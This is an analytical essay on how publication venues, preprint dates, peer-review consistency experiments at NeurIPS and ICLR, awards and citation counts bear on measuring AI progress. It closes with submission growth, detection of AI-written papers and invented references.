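Bau Lab's list can be used to check the tie between NeurIPS and *Nature*, because its compilers had no interest in venues and didn't record them. Looking up the formal publication of its 51 entries, dated from 1943 to 2025, puts ten at NeurIPS, six in *Nature*, five at CVPR, four at ICLR and three at ICML. The rest are scattered over many journals, books and smaller conferences, except for GPT-2 and the scaling laws, which again have no formal venue.

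NeurIPS therefore has a clear lead, and the tie in the table looks like a chance effect of which 20 results were included. Seventeen of Bau Lab's entries have a counterpart in the table, sometimes in an earlier version. Of the other 34, five appeared at NeurIPS and one in *Nature*. The *Nature* paper is a study of neurons in the human brain and contains no machine learning.

This is only one list, it covers only deep learning, and the researchers who compiled it presumably read a lot of NeurIPS papers, so it is weak evidence of how venues rank in general.

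### Journals early and late

Of the seven journal articles in the table, three (backpropagation, LSTM and LeNet) appeared before 2000. The other four (DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and DeepSeek-R1) appeared in *Nature* in 2015 or later.

Bau Lab's list has the same pattern. Of its 22 entries up to 2011, 14 were journal articles. Of its 29 later entries, 23 were conference papers and only four were journal articles, again all in *Nature*.

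The early group is easy to explain. NeurIPS first met in 1987, the year after the backpropagation article, and people who worked on neural networks often belonged to other fields with their own journals. Much of the older theory is in those journals. George Cybenko's 1989 proof that a simple network can approximate any continuous function, for example, appeared in *Mathematics of Control, Signals and Systems*.

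The later articles mostly describe finished systems that did something a non-specialist could appreciate, such as winning at Go or predicting the shape of a protein. Adam and batch normalisation probably affected the field's daily work more than AlphaGo did, but they are tools for training networks, and it's hard to imagine them in *Nature*. A count of *Nature* papers would therefore capture showcase results but miss most of the methods that made them possible.

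DeepSeek-R1 is a slightly different case, because the *Nature* article came eight months after the whole field had started to use and copy the model. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for the journal, which is rare for an AI company. One reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, thought DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Formal publication added checking and detail, but its date had little to do with when the advance happened.

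Searching only journals can be badly misleading. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications*, Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez (2024) searched the Science Citation Index Expanded, which covers mainly journals, for papers with at least 100 citations. They date GANs to 2020 because a version of the paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* that year, six years after the preprint.

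Their search also found 35 highly cited articles in *Theriogenology*, a journal of animal reproduction, and 33 in the *Journal of Dairy Science*, the same number as in *Nature*. "AI" is also short for artificial insemination. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez tried to exclude that meaning, but many cattle papers evidently remained in the results.

### Workshops and results with no formal venue

A workshop is a small meeting, usually attached to a conference, where researchers present early or unfinished work. Reviewers check these papers less thoroughly than conference papers, and organisers often don't publish proceedings. Two of the 20 results were presented at workshops, DQN at NeurIPS and word2vec at ICLR.

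Workshop papers complicate counting by venue because references to them usually include the host conference's name. Someone who mistook them for conference papers would credit DQN to NeurIPS and word2vec to ICLR. The count of formal publications would then be six for NeurIPS and four for *Nature*, with ICLR rising to two. Excluding workshops altogether would omit word2vec and date DQN to 2015, by which time other groups had been building on it for a year.

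Besides word2vec, the results without a formal venue are GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-4, all three from OpenAI. They were widely read anyway, and a company that can reach the whole field through its own website needs a conference less than a PhD student does. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training methods from its report, so reviewers would have had little to examine.

Requiring formal publication removes one of the 12 results that first appeared before 2018 and three of the eight that appeared from 2018 on. These numbers are small, but if a larger list followed the same pattern, the rule would make recent progress look slower than it was.

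Most preprints eventually appear in a formal venue. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017 and found that 77% had been formally published.

arXiv's own records listed a publication venue for only 28.7% of the papers. Searches for the same title and first author in two bibliographic databases found venues for another 37%. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT to match a further 11% or so, which had been published under different titles. Chinchilla's preprint, for example, is called "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", but its NeurIPS paper is called "An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training". A program that looks for identical titles would list Chinchilla as unpublished.

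### How preprints became normal

Computer scientists shared unreviewed papers long before most of them used arXiv. Universities issued technical reports, such as those on backpropagation and LSTM. From the 1990s, researchers also put papers on their own web pages. arXiv started in 1991 and served mainly physicists. In 1998 it joined with the ACM and others to open a computer science section, which few people used for the first ten years.

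Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for 82,427 papers from 63 of the most selective computer science conferences. The share they found rose from under 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. It was over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science, and close to zero in some other areas. These figures are slightly too low because they accepted only exact title matches and ignored other servers.

In machine learning the share has probably kept rising, since *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* puts it at around 80% for the biggest conferences in recent years.

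One reason for the change is that an author whose paper is rejected from a conference has to wait months for the next deadline, and may go through this several times. Sutton and Gong call this "conference ping-pong" and suspect that it happens more often to groundbreaking papers, because reviewers find them harder to understand. A preprint lets people read the paper in the meantime. Once enough deep learning researchers were posting preprints, the others had to follow arXiv to keep up.

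In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction why they post preprints. Nine described preprinting as a norm of their community, and one had learned it from her adviser without ever discussing it. Others wanted to be noticed among the huge number of papers, or feared that a rival would publish the same idea first. A preprint's permanent date stamp protects its authors if a competing paper appears during review. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common each motive is, but the motives fit the fact that preprinting grew fastest where competition was most intense.

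Conference rules also mattered. NeurIPS and ICML allowed preprints early. ACL was wary of them because they can reveal authors' names to reviewers, and in 2017 it rejected without review any paper whose authors had not disclosed that it was on arXiv. It also used to forbid authors from posting or publicising a paper in the period before submission. In an interview with Zhou and colleagues, one researcher said that ACL had since dropped this rule and that people in the field now post papers earlier.

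These rules affect what an arXiv date means. In 2017, 65% of ICML papers were on arXiv, and 48% were posted before the conference announced its decisions. At ACL the figures were 46% and 9%. Most arXiv dates for that year's ACL papers therefore reflect when authors learned their paper was accepted, so comparing them with ICML dates would make language research look a few months slower than it was.

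### Why the preprint date is usually better

The most useful date for timing progress is when other researchers could first learn about a result and build on it, which for most recent work is the preprint date. For example, GPT-2's paper came out in February 2019 and discusses BERT, which NAACL didn't publish until June. Sutton and Gong describe conference sessions that included both an influential paper and a follow-up to it.

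Variation in the lag distorts a timeline more than the length of the lag does. If every formal publication came exactly six months late, the whole timeline would shift by six months and the order of events would stay the same. In the table, the median lag is 6.5 months, but the range is from zero to 27, which is enough to change the order. DQN came before GANs, and ResNet came before AlphaGo, but the formal dates put GANs and AlphaGo first.

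*The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) examined papers that went from arXiv to peer-reviewed journals and found that the delay between the two had not fallen significantly over the years.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that tested large language models, many of them for medical use. It reports how old the newest model tested in each publication was on the day the publication came out. The median age was 218 days for preprints, 504.5 for journal articles and 509 for conference papers. Conference papers therefore tested models about as old as those in journal articles, despite conferences' reputation for speed.

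The difference of more than nine months isn't all publication lag, because the preprints and the articles were mostly different papers. When Gabashvili compared preprints on the day of posting with journal articles on the day the journal received them, before any review, the preprints still tested newer models, by an average of 109 days after adjustment for year and source. Among the articles published after a newer model had replaced the one they tested, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. Much of the delay comes from doing the research and writing it up, so choosing a different publication date can't remove it.

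*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) provides a precedent for using the earliest date. It studied 4,392 papers from leading computer science conferences and recorded the first arXiv version of each. It left out papers that had never been on arXiv, but a history of landmarks can't exclude them, because it would then omit results such as AlphaGo.

The arXiv date isn't always the right one, either. Of the 2017 conference papers that Sutton and Gong found on arXiv, 44% were posted only after the conference made its decision, and some authors upload papers years later. Anyone compiling these dates should use the earliest one from any source.

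Even the earliest public date can be later than the achievement. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the match until the *Nature* article was ready in January 2016.

The opposite problem is that a first version may describe much less than the final one. DQN played seven Atari games in the 2013 workshop paper and 49 in the *Nature* paper, with changes to the training method that made it more stable, so both dates are worth recording.

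## Do reviewers and award committees recognise important work?

Historians can credit a landmark paper to a conference only if the conference's reviewers accepted it. NeurIPS has twice measured how much acceptance depends on which reviewers a paper gets, by having two separate committees review the same submissions.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran while in charge of selecting papers for NeurIPS 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions for both to judge independently. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted any of these papers that either committee wanted.

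Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of this experiment from 2021. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. Neither committee knew about the other copy.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
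|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee didn't share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The 23% disagreement rate and the loss of half the accepted papers describe the same decisions. The disagreement rate is lower because it is a share of all submissions, and both committees rejected most of them. The 2021 committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper.

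The published figures are easy to mix up. Cortes and Lawrence give the 2014 disagreement rate as 25.0%, although 43 out of 166 is 25.9%. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that 50.6% appears in accounts of both the 2014 and 2021 experiments, with opposite meanings. In 2014 it was the share of one committee's acceptances that the other confirmed, and in 2021 it was the share that the other did not confirm.

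The 2014 result was quite uncertain because it rested on only 87 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the true share of accepted papers that would be accepted again in a second review could be from 38% to a little over 60%. The larger experiment found almost the same share, so the estimate of about half now looks fairly reliable for NeurIPS in those years.

Many of the disagreements were mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the disputed papers what had happened, the chairs described the paper as borderline in 48% of their responses. But in 24 cases the two committees reached opposite decisions unanimously. The experiment itself may have increased the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into replying to the committee that seemed to like their paper.

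The two committees agreed even less about which papers were best. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as orals, which are full talks, or spotlights, which get less attention than orals but more than posters. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common.

The other committee was also no less likely to reject a spotlight than a poster. In the full results, it rejected 26 of the 48 spotlights (54%) and 177 of the 347 posters (51%). There were only six orals, and the other committee accepted all of them as posters.

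### More recent estimates

No machine learning conference seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. But ICLR makes its review scores public, and two studies from late 2026 use them to estimate what a second committee would decide.

Huang took the final scores from 2017 to 2025, estimated how much of their variation came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, and simulated pairs of committees. These disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. The estimates are probably a little low. For conditions like those at NeurIPS in 2021, with four reviewers per paper, Huang's method predicted 21.9% disagreement, and the real figure was 26.6%. (That is higher than the 23.0% in the table because it leaves out 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews.)

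Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reached a gloomier conclusion from reviewers' scores from before any discussion. In their model, a new set of reviewers would keep 56% of the accepted list for ICLR 2023 but only 47% of the list for ICLR 2027, whose first reviews came out in November 2026. The estimated chance that ICLR would reject a paper that would rank in the top tenth if many independent reviewers read it rose from 13% to 25%.

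More than half of the accepted list's decline came in the final year, and in the model the review format accounts for most of that year's drop. Papers averaged about three reviews instead of nearly four, and reviewers chose from four ratings instead of six, so many papers tied at the cutoff.

The two studies can both be right, because reviewers' scores move closer together during discussion. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. The reviewers may have learned from the authors' replies, or they may simply have compromised. The 2021 experiment suggests compromise, because discussion barely changed the correlation between its two committees' average scores, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs also complain that some reviewers raised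 their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated decisions from first-round scores alone, so their 47% reflects the weakness of those scores and isn't a forecast of what a real second committee would do.

*APRES* (2026) ran a parallel version of the NeurIPS experiments with language models as the committees and found that they could be significantly more consistent than the human committees. But consistent decisions can still be bad. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. The committees would agree with each other, but their choices would be worthless.

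### What a second draw does to a count

If about half of the accepted papers would change under a second committee, acceptance is real but weak evidence of a single paper's quality. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. A historian who treats acceptance at NeurIPS as a mark of importance is relying on a distinction that many similar papers missed by chance.

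Disagreement between reviewers hardly changes the number of accepted papers, because conferences accept a fairly steady share of submissions. The two 2021 committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, even though they had only 99 in common.

Landmark counts are more fragile because landmarks are rare. Imagine that researchers submit 20 future landmarks to a conference every year, and each has an even chance of getting in. The average would be ten a year. But in about one year in four, the conference would end up with seven or fewer, or with 13 or more, although nothing about the research had changed. With 200 future landmarks, the total would usually fall between 86 and 114, so chance would matter much less. (An even chance is probably too pessimistic for papers that most reviewers would like, and better odds would make the totals steadier.)

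Comparisons between venues are even worse, because rejected papers are often submitted to another venue. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680. Other venues had published 427 of those, including 72 at AAAI, 57 at AISTATS (a conference on AI and statistics) and 33 at ICML.

Suppose 20 landmarks are all submitted to one conference, which has an even chance of accepting each, and a second conference takes whatever the first rejects. Each rejection lowers one total and raises the other, so it changes the difference between them by two. The conferences would average ten landmarks each, yet about half the time one would lead by four or more. Leads this small are common in landmark lists, including the earlier ones for NeurIPS and *Nature*, and don't show that one venue selects better than another.

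Rejections of important papers affect a count for the whole field least, because a rejected paper that another venue publishes stays in the record, perhaps with a later formal publication date.

The errors described so far are random and average out over many papers, but a change in reviewing standards would not. If 100 excellent papers were submitted to ICLR in each of two years, and their risk of rejection rose from 13% to 25%, the conference would publish 87 of them in the first year and 75 in the second. That would look like a 14% decline in excellent research.

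### Review scores and later citations

The experiments measure whether reviewers agree with each other, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence therefore compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the comparison.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could find, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

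Part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.22 may come from the selection of papers. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and such a narrow range makes a pattern hard to find. The figure for rejected papers leaves out nearly half of them, which Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace.

Other questions on the 2014 review form predicted citations slightly better. Among accepted papers, reviewers' answers on whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

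Later research has found similarly weak relationships between review scores and citations among accepted papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers and a negligible one for NeurIPS. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that, across all ICLR 2020 submissions, most of the link between scores and citations came from acceptance, because papers at the conference get more attention. It found no link among spotlights alone or among orals alone.

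*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a more favorable result among 126 ICLR submissions. The ten papers that human reviewers scored highest included five of the 13 most cited, compared with about one expected by chance. But the sample was small, and it mixed accepted and rejected papers, so the publicity that comes with acceptance could explain some of the overlap.

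Authors may be better judges than reviewers, at least of their own papers. In 2023, ICML asked authors who submitted several papers to rank them. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that these rankings predicted citations better than review scores did, and that the scores failed to pick out the papers with the most impact. Authors know their own work well, but they may also promote their favorites harder, which would make the rankings partly self-fulfilling.

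### Landmarks that reviewers turned down

The best-known failure involves word2vec, a method for representing words as numbers. Its first paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), received "strong reject" ratings from reviewers at the first ICLR, according to a forum post, CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*. The paper ended up as a workshop poster.

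Overwork is a poor explanation for why ICLR 2013 left word2vec out of its main conference, because the reviewers had few papers to read. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* lists 67 submissions, of which ICLR accepted 23 for the main conference, sent 32 to the workshop and rejected 12.

The follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, appeared at NeurIPS later that year. It won the NeurIPS test-of-time award in 2023, as The Decoder reported. The forum post wrongly attributes that award to the paper ICLR rejected, an easy mistake because people call both papers "word2vec".

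*ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), a website that counts papers and citations, lists 47,498 citations for the first paper and 47,769 for the second as of December 2025. It also lists the first as an ordinary ICLR poster. Anyone using that list would credit ICLR with recognising a paper that its reviewers had kept out, and would rank it as the most cited poster in the conference's history.

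Word2vec isn't the only case. CSPaper's *Rejection ≠ Failure* describes another paper that NeurIPS rejected and that later won the 2025 test-of-time award at AISTATS. The website also lists a paper with 19,629 citations that ICLR rejected.

Stories like these show that reviewers can miss a landmark paper, but not how often they do, because people remember the rejected papers that became famous and rarely discuss the thousands that didn't. The same tally includes 17,379 rejected ICLR papers, with a median of one citation.

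A rejected paper's later success doesn't prove that the rejection was a mistake. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which studied the 1,000 most cited papers that were first rejected and later published, makes this point about its own data. Authors usually revise a paper before sending it elsewhere, so the version that became famous may be better than the one the reviewers saw.

### Best-paper and test-of-time awards

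Many conferences give best-paper awards when they publish the papers, and test-of-time awards about ten years later. Test-of-time committees can therefore look at whether a paper mattered, which best-paper committees have to guess.

Nine of the 20 famous results in the earlier table appeared in the main track of a conference. ResNet, BERT, GPT-3 and Chinchilla won best-paper awards at the time. The other five didn't, but four of them (AlexNet, GANs, Adam and batch normalisation) have since won test-of-time awards. The fifth, the Transformer paper, isn't ten years old yet.

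Four out of nine is impressive, given that a conference awards only a handful of prizes among hundreds or thousands of papers. But the committees had some help, because GPT-3 and ResNet had each been public for a little over six months by the time they won, and ResNet had already won the main image-recognition contest. The Transformer had also been public for about six months when NeurIPS gave its 2017 prizes to other papers. By December 2025, the Transformer paper had 184,033 citations, far more than any other paper in the tally.

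Counting how many famous papers won prizes doesn't show how many prize-winning papers became famous. *CausalCite* (2023) comes closer to measuring this. It compared each of 74 best papers from ten leading AI conferences with five random papers from the same conference and year. The correlation between winning the prize and a citation-based measure of influence was 0.348, compared with 0.639 for test-of-time awards. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks, because test-of-time committees could check the citations before choosing.

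Some best-paper choices have been controversial from the start. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) cites published critiques of ICML's 2022 and 2023 outstanding-paper awards. It suggests that if a committee chooses a paper that its own authors ranked low, the organisers should ask for more evidence.

Selecting papers for talks gives similar results on a larger scale. The most cited NeurIPS paper of each year from 2012 to 2024 was an oral three times, a spotlight twice and a poster eight times. Only about 2% of accepted NeurIPS papers in the tally are orals, so three out of 13 is much better than chance. But anyone who looked only at orals would miss AlexNet, GANs and the Transformer.

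Test-of-time awards are a more reliable guide to importance, but each conference considers only its own papers, so the awards can't show which good papers it rejected. In 2025, ICLR's chairs reviewed the papers from ICLR 2015 and chose Adam (ICLR, 2025). The first award, in 2024, covered two years of papers and went to the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate new examples.

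Awards alone also can't measure the pace of progress, because committees give out a fixed number of them. ICLR, for example, named one winner and one runner-up each time.

### Why some venues have higher citation averages

If reviewers at one conference were better at finding important work, its papers might be cited more. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao et al., 2025) compared 60,406 full-length papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. The average paper had about 230 citations at ICLR, 127 at NeurIPS, 56 at AAAI and 37 at IJCAI. Among the language conferences, the average was 163 at NAACL, 98 at ACL and 81 at EMNLP.

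These averages are a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited. ICLR's average was more than twice ACL's, but the medians were close, at 35 citations for ICLR and 32 for ACL. NAACL had a higher average than ACL but a lower median.

The average is far above the median because citation counts have no upper limit and a handful of papers receive extraordinarily many. In the website's tally, NeurIPS has 2,685 spotlights with an average of 193 citations. The Transformer paper alone accounts for more than a third of those citations. Without it, the average would be about 124, while the median would stay at about 13.

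A single highly cited paper has a larger effect on the average at smaller conferences. NAACL had 2,540 papers in Ma and colleagues' data, so one paper with 100,000 citations would add about 39 to its average citations per paper. NAACL published BERT, which is probably a large part of why its average is so high.

Ma and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the citations of each conference's papers. It is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few papers have nearly all of them. The coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.8 for every conference.

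A venue's average citation count reflects both how often it publishes landmark papers and how good its ordinary papers are. For a history of landmarks, the first matters more, and counting papers above a citation threshold measures that more directly. Ma and colleagues count a paper as a milestone only if it has at least 1,000 citations. By this measure, ICLR has the highest share of milestone papers at 2.9%, compared with 1.5% at NeurIPS and 0.2% at IJCAI.

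Even that difference may have little to do with the judgement of ICLR's reviewers. ICLR began as a deep learning conference just before deep learning came to dominate the field, so it received many papers on the most popular subject. AAAI covers all of AI, including areas with far fewer researchers to cite each other's work. We would need to know what each conference rejected to tell whether its reviewers chose well or it received good submissions to begin with.

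### Peer review as a filter

Defenders of peer review usually argue that it removes weak papers better than it ranks strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence reached this conclusion about papers submitted in 2014, because review scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations among the rejected papers and no correlation among the accepted ones. But 0.22 is small, so reviewers were only somewhat better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

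The consistency experiments support this defence less than they seem to. In 2021, one committee rejected 85% of the papers that the other rejected, but accepted only 49% of those that the other accepted. Because both committees rejected most papers, random decisions would have produced agreement on 77% of rejections, only 8 percentage points lower than the actual rate.

Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation suggests that peer review tends to select better papers, but imperfectly. For ICLR 2027, they estimate that the median accepted paper would be better than 75% of submissions, and the median rejected paper better than 38%, but that 22% of accepted papers would come from the bottom half of submissions. They define quality as whatever independent reviewers would agree on, so these estimates can't account for mistakes that all reviewers share.

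Citations might show whether reviewers recognise important work, but they overstate how well reviewers do, because rejection makes a paper harder to find. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that only 28.8% of rejected ICLR submissions remained visible as preprints. The others had little chance to become influential, whatever their quality.

*Catalyst Papers* also compared reviewers' scores at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of how far each paper later changed the direction of research, and found essentially no relationship. It doesn't conclude that peer review has failed, because reviewers may be selecting for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, and a paper can have all of these without changing the field. This is a reasonable defence, since reviewers have a few weeks to check whether a paper is sound and can't wait to see whether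 it influences later research.

Anyone compiling a list of landmark papers has to search workshops, preprints and other conferences for those that reviewers rejected, such as the first word2vec paper.

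## What do counts of all the papers at a venue measure?

Counting every paper avoids having to decide which results matter, which is the hardest step in compiling a list of landmarks. But the count can grow for reasons that have little to do with progress in AI.

### The AI Index's totals

Stanford HAI's AI Index has one of the broadest counts of AI publications. It reports about 102,000 from 2013 and 258,000 from 2024, an average growth of 9% a year. The figures come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, and include only work in English.

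A program called the CSO Classifier selects the publications that count as AI research. It compares each publication's title and abstract with a map of 15,000 computer science topics, looking first for exact mentions of a topic and then for words with related meanings. Finally, it discards topics that don't fit with the others and adds the broader areas that the rest belong to. A paper on prompt engineering can therefore count as AI research even if it never uses the term "AI".

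The classifier applies the same test to papers from every year, which no panel of experts could do for so many papers. But a paper that uses a standard image classifier to spot diseased crops can count as much as the paper that introduced that classifier. The total could also rise without more research, for example if OpenAlex added more small journals or if researchers in China published more of their work in English.

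Stanford HAI also divides the publications by type of venue. Conference publications rose from about 37,000 in 2013 to 62,000 in 2024, but their share of the total fell from 36.6% to 23.8% because all other publications roughly tripled.

Publication lag may explain part of the fall in the conference share. Another 62,500 of the 2024 publications were on preprint servers such as arXiv, and some will later appear at conferences. But about half would have to appear there to bring the share back to 36.6%. Stanford HAI also describes the decline as steady since 2013, so lag in the latest year is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

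The journal share is less reliable. Stanford HAI gives it as 62.8% for 2024 in the text, but its chart shows 124,000 journal publications, or 48% of the total. The chart's figure for conferences roughly matches the text, so the 62.8% is probably a mistake.

### Growth at the leading conferences

The AI Index's total counts a paper at an obscure conference the same as one at NeurIPS. The leading conferences have also grown much faster than the total. According to NeurIPS, its submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year.

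ICLR has grown even faster. The early figures below come from Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from an ICLR fact sheet (2026). Hiemstra gave the 2027 figure on social media in October 2026.

| Meeting | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2013 | 67 | 23 | 34% |
| ICLR 2017 | 490 | 198 | 40% |
| ICLR 2018 | 1,013 | 337 | 33% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
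| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | – | – |

ICLR 2027 has no acceptance figure yet because the organisers plan to announce decisions on 16 December, according to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese news article about the first round of reviews.

The figure of 60,000 is less certain than the others because it is a round number from a social media post. Hiemstra's post included a screenshot of another post, which said that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all earlier meetings combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972 for 2026. ICLR's own figure for that year is 19,525, so the larger number is almost certainly a running total since 2013. Treating it as a yearly figure would imply that submissions grew by only 7% in 2027, when they apparently tripled.

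Acceptance rates also depend on which papers are counted as submissions. In its retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR (2026) reported that authors withdrew 5,042 papers and organisers desk-rejected 779 for breaking the rules. The acceptance rate was 27% when these papers were included and 39% among the 13,763 papers that received a decision on their merits.

NeurIPS has a similar problem with tracks, which are separate streams of papers with their own reviewers and standards. Its 21,575 submissions were to the main track alone. It also has a track for datasets and benchmarks, and one for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Including these tracks in some years but not others would create a false jump in the count.

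### What makes the numbers grow

The simplest explanation for the growth is that more people do machine learning research. Participation in NeurIPS grew about tenfold, from 2,581 people in 2014 to about 26,400 in 2025, while submissions grew about thirteenfold. Most of the growth in submissions may therefore have come from the larger number of researchers. The comparison is crude because many participants don't submit papers and many authors don't attend.

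Attendance at ICLR fell from 11,137 in 2025 to 9,954 in 2026, while submissions rose by 68%. Attendance depends partly on where a conference meets, but the figures at least suggest that researchers are now submitting more papers each.

In a September 2026 post about its new submission rules, ICLR says that established researchers as well as newcomers feel pressure to produce more papers as jobs become more competitive.

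Newcomers also change the mix of submissions. About 20% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. Some of these papers were excellent, but ICLR accepted them at about half the rate of the others, even among papers that reached full review.

Resubmission inflates submission counts further, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it counts again. Suppose authors resubmit each paper until a conference accepts it, and every attempt has the same chance *p* of success. The average paper then needs 1/*p* submissions, which is four if conferences accept a quarter of submissions and three if they accept a third. Lowering the acceptance rate from a third to a quarter would therefore eventually raise submissions by a third, even if researchers wrote papers at the same rate as before.

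In practice, many authors give up. If they stopped after three attempts, the stricter policy would raise the average from about 2.1 to about 2.3 submissions per paper, an increase of only about 10%.

Accepted papers are a better measure here, because a paper normally isn't submitted again once a conference accepts it. But that count also depends on how selective conferences choose to be. If ICLR had kept its 2025 acceptance rate in 2026, it would have accepted nearly 900 more papers from the same submissions, and its accepted total would have grown by 68% instead of 45%.

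NeurIPS kept its acceptance rate in 2025 close to that of earlier years. A conference that always accepts about a quarter of submissions will publish twice as many papers when submissions double, whatever the papers contain. NeurIPS reports that growth has made its reviewing noisier, since it had to recruit more first-time area chairs and find reviewers for topics that few people know well. This noise adds to the disagreement between reviewers that NeurIPS measured in its own experiments.

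### Limits on submissions

Some conferences have started to limit how many papers people can submit. For 2027, ICLR set a maximum of 20 per author and allowed authors only one submission without a co-author qualified to review. AISTATS set a maximum of 12 for the same year, or three for authors who had never had a paper accepted at AISTATS, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS.

The limit of 20 submissions per author can't have reduced ICLR's total by much, because fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before. The limit for teams without a qualified reviewer probably matters more, because about 40% of the papers from such teams at ICLR 2026 had authors who submitted several of these papers.

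If the reported 60,000 is right, ICLR's submissions tripled from 2026 to 2027 despite both limits. The total might have been higher without them, so this growth is not a reliable measure even of how much people wanted to submit. A strict new limit could also make a conference's submissions fall in a year when researchers wrote more papers than ever.

### AI-written papers and invented references

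ICLR points out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. But AI can now produce what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects" for people who don't know the subject and can't check the claims.

The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 gives some idea of how common AI-written text has become. NeurIPS ran Pangram, a program that detects such text, on all 969 submissions. Pangram divides a paper into passages and flags each one that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. It flagged every passage in 273 papers, or 28.2%. This suggests substantial use of AI throughout those papers, though AI may not have written every word.

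NeurIPS decided to desk-reject 178 of the position paper submissions and to request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. These figures are a poor guide to the main track because position papers don't need experiments, which probably makes them easier to generate than most machine learning papers.

Invented references are easier to check than writing style, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Language models sometimes make up plausible titles, and authors who don't check them leave evidence that they used a model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such titles among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

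They searched for each title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1% of references. They then used a language model to remove items that weren't academic papers, such as news stories, and to correct titles that their software had misread. After another database search, 1.54% of the references still had no match. They removed some of these after a last search on Google Scholar.

Some real references also fail every search, so Zhao and colleagues estimated invented references from the rise in the unmatched share above its level before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

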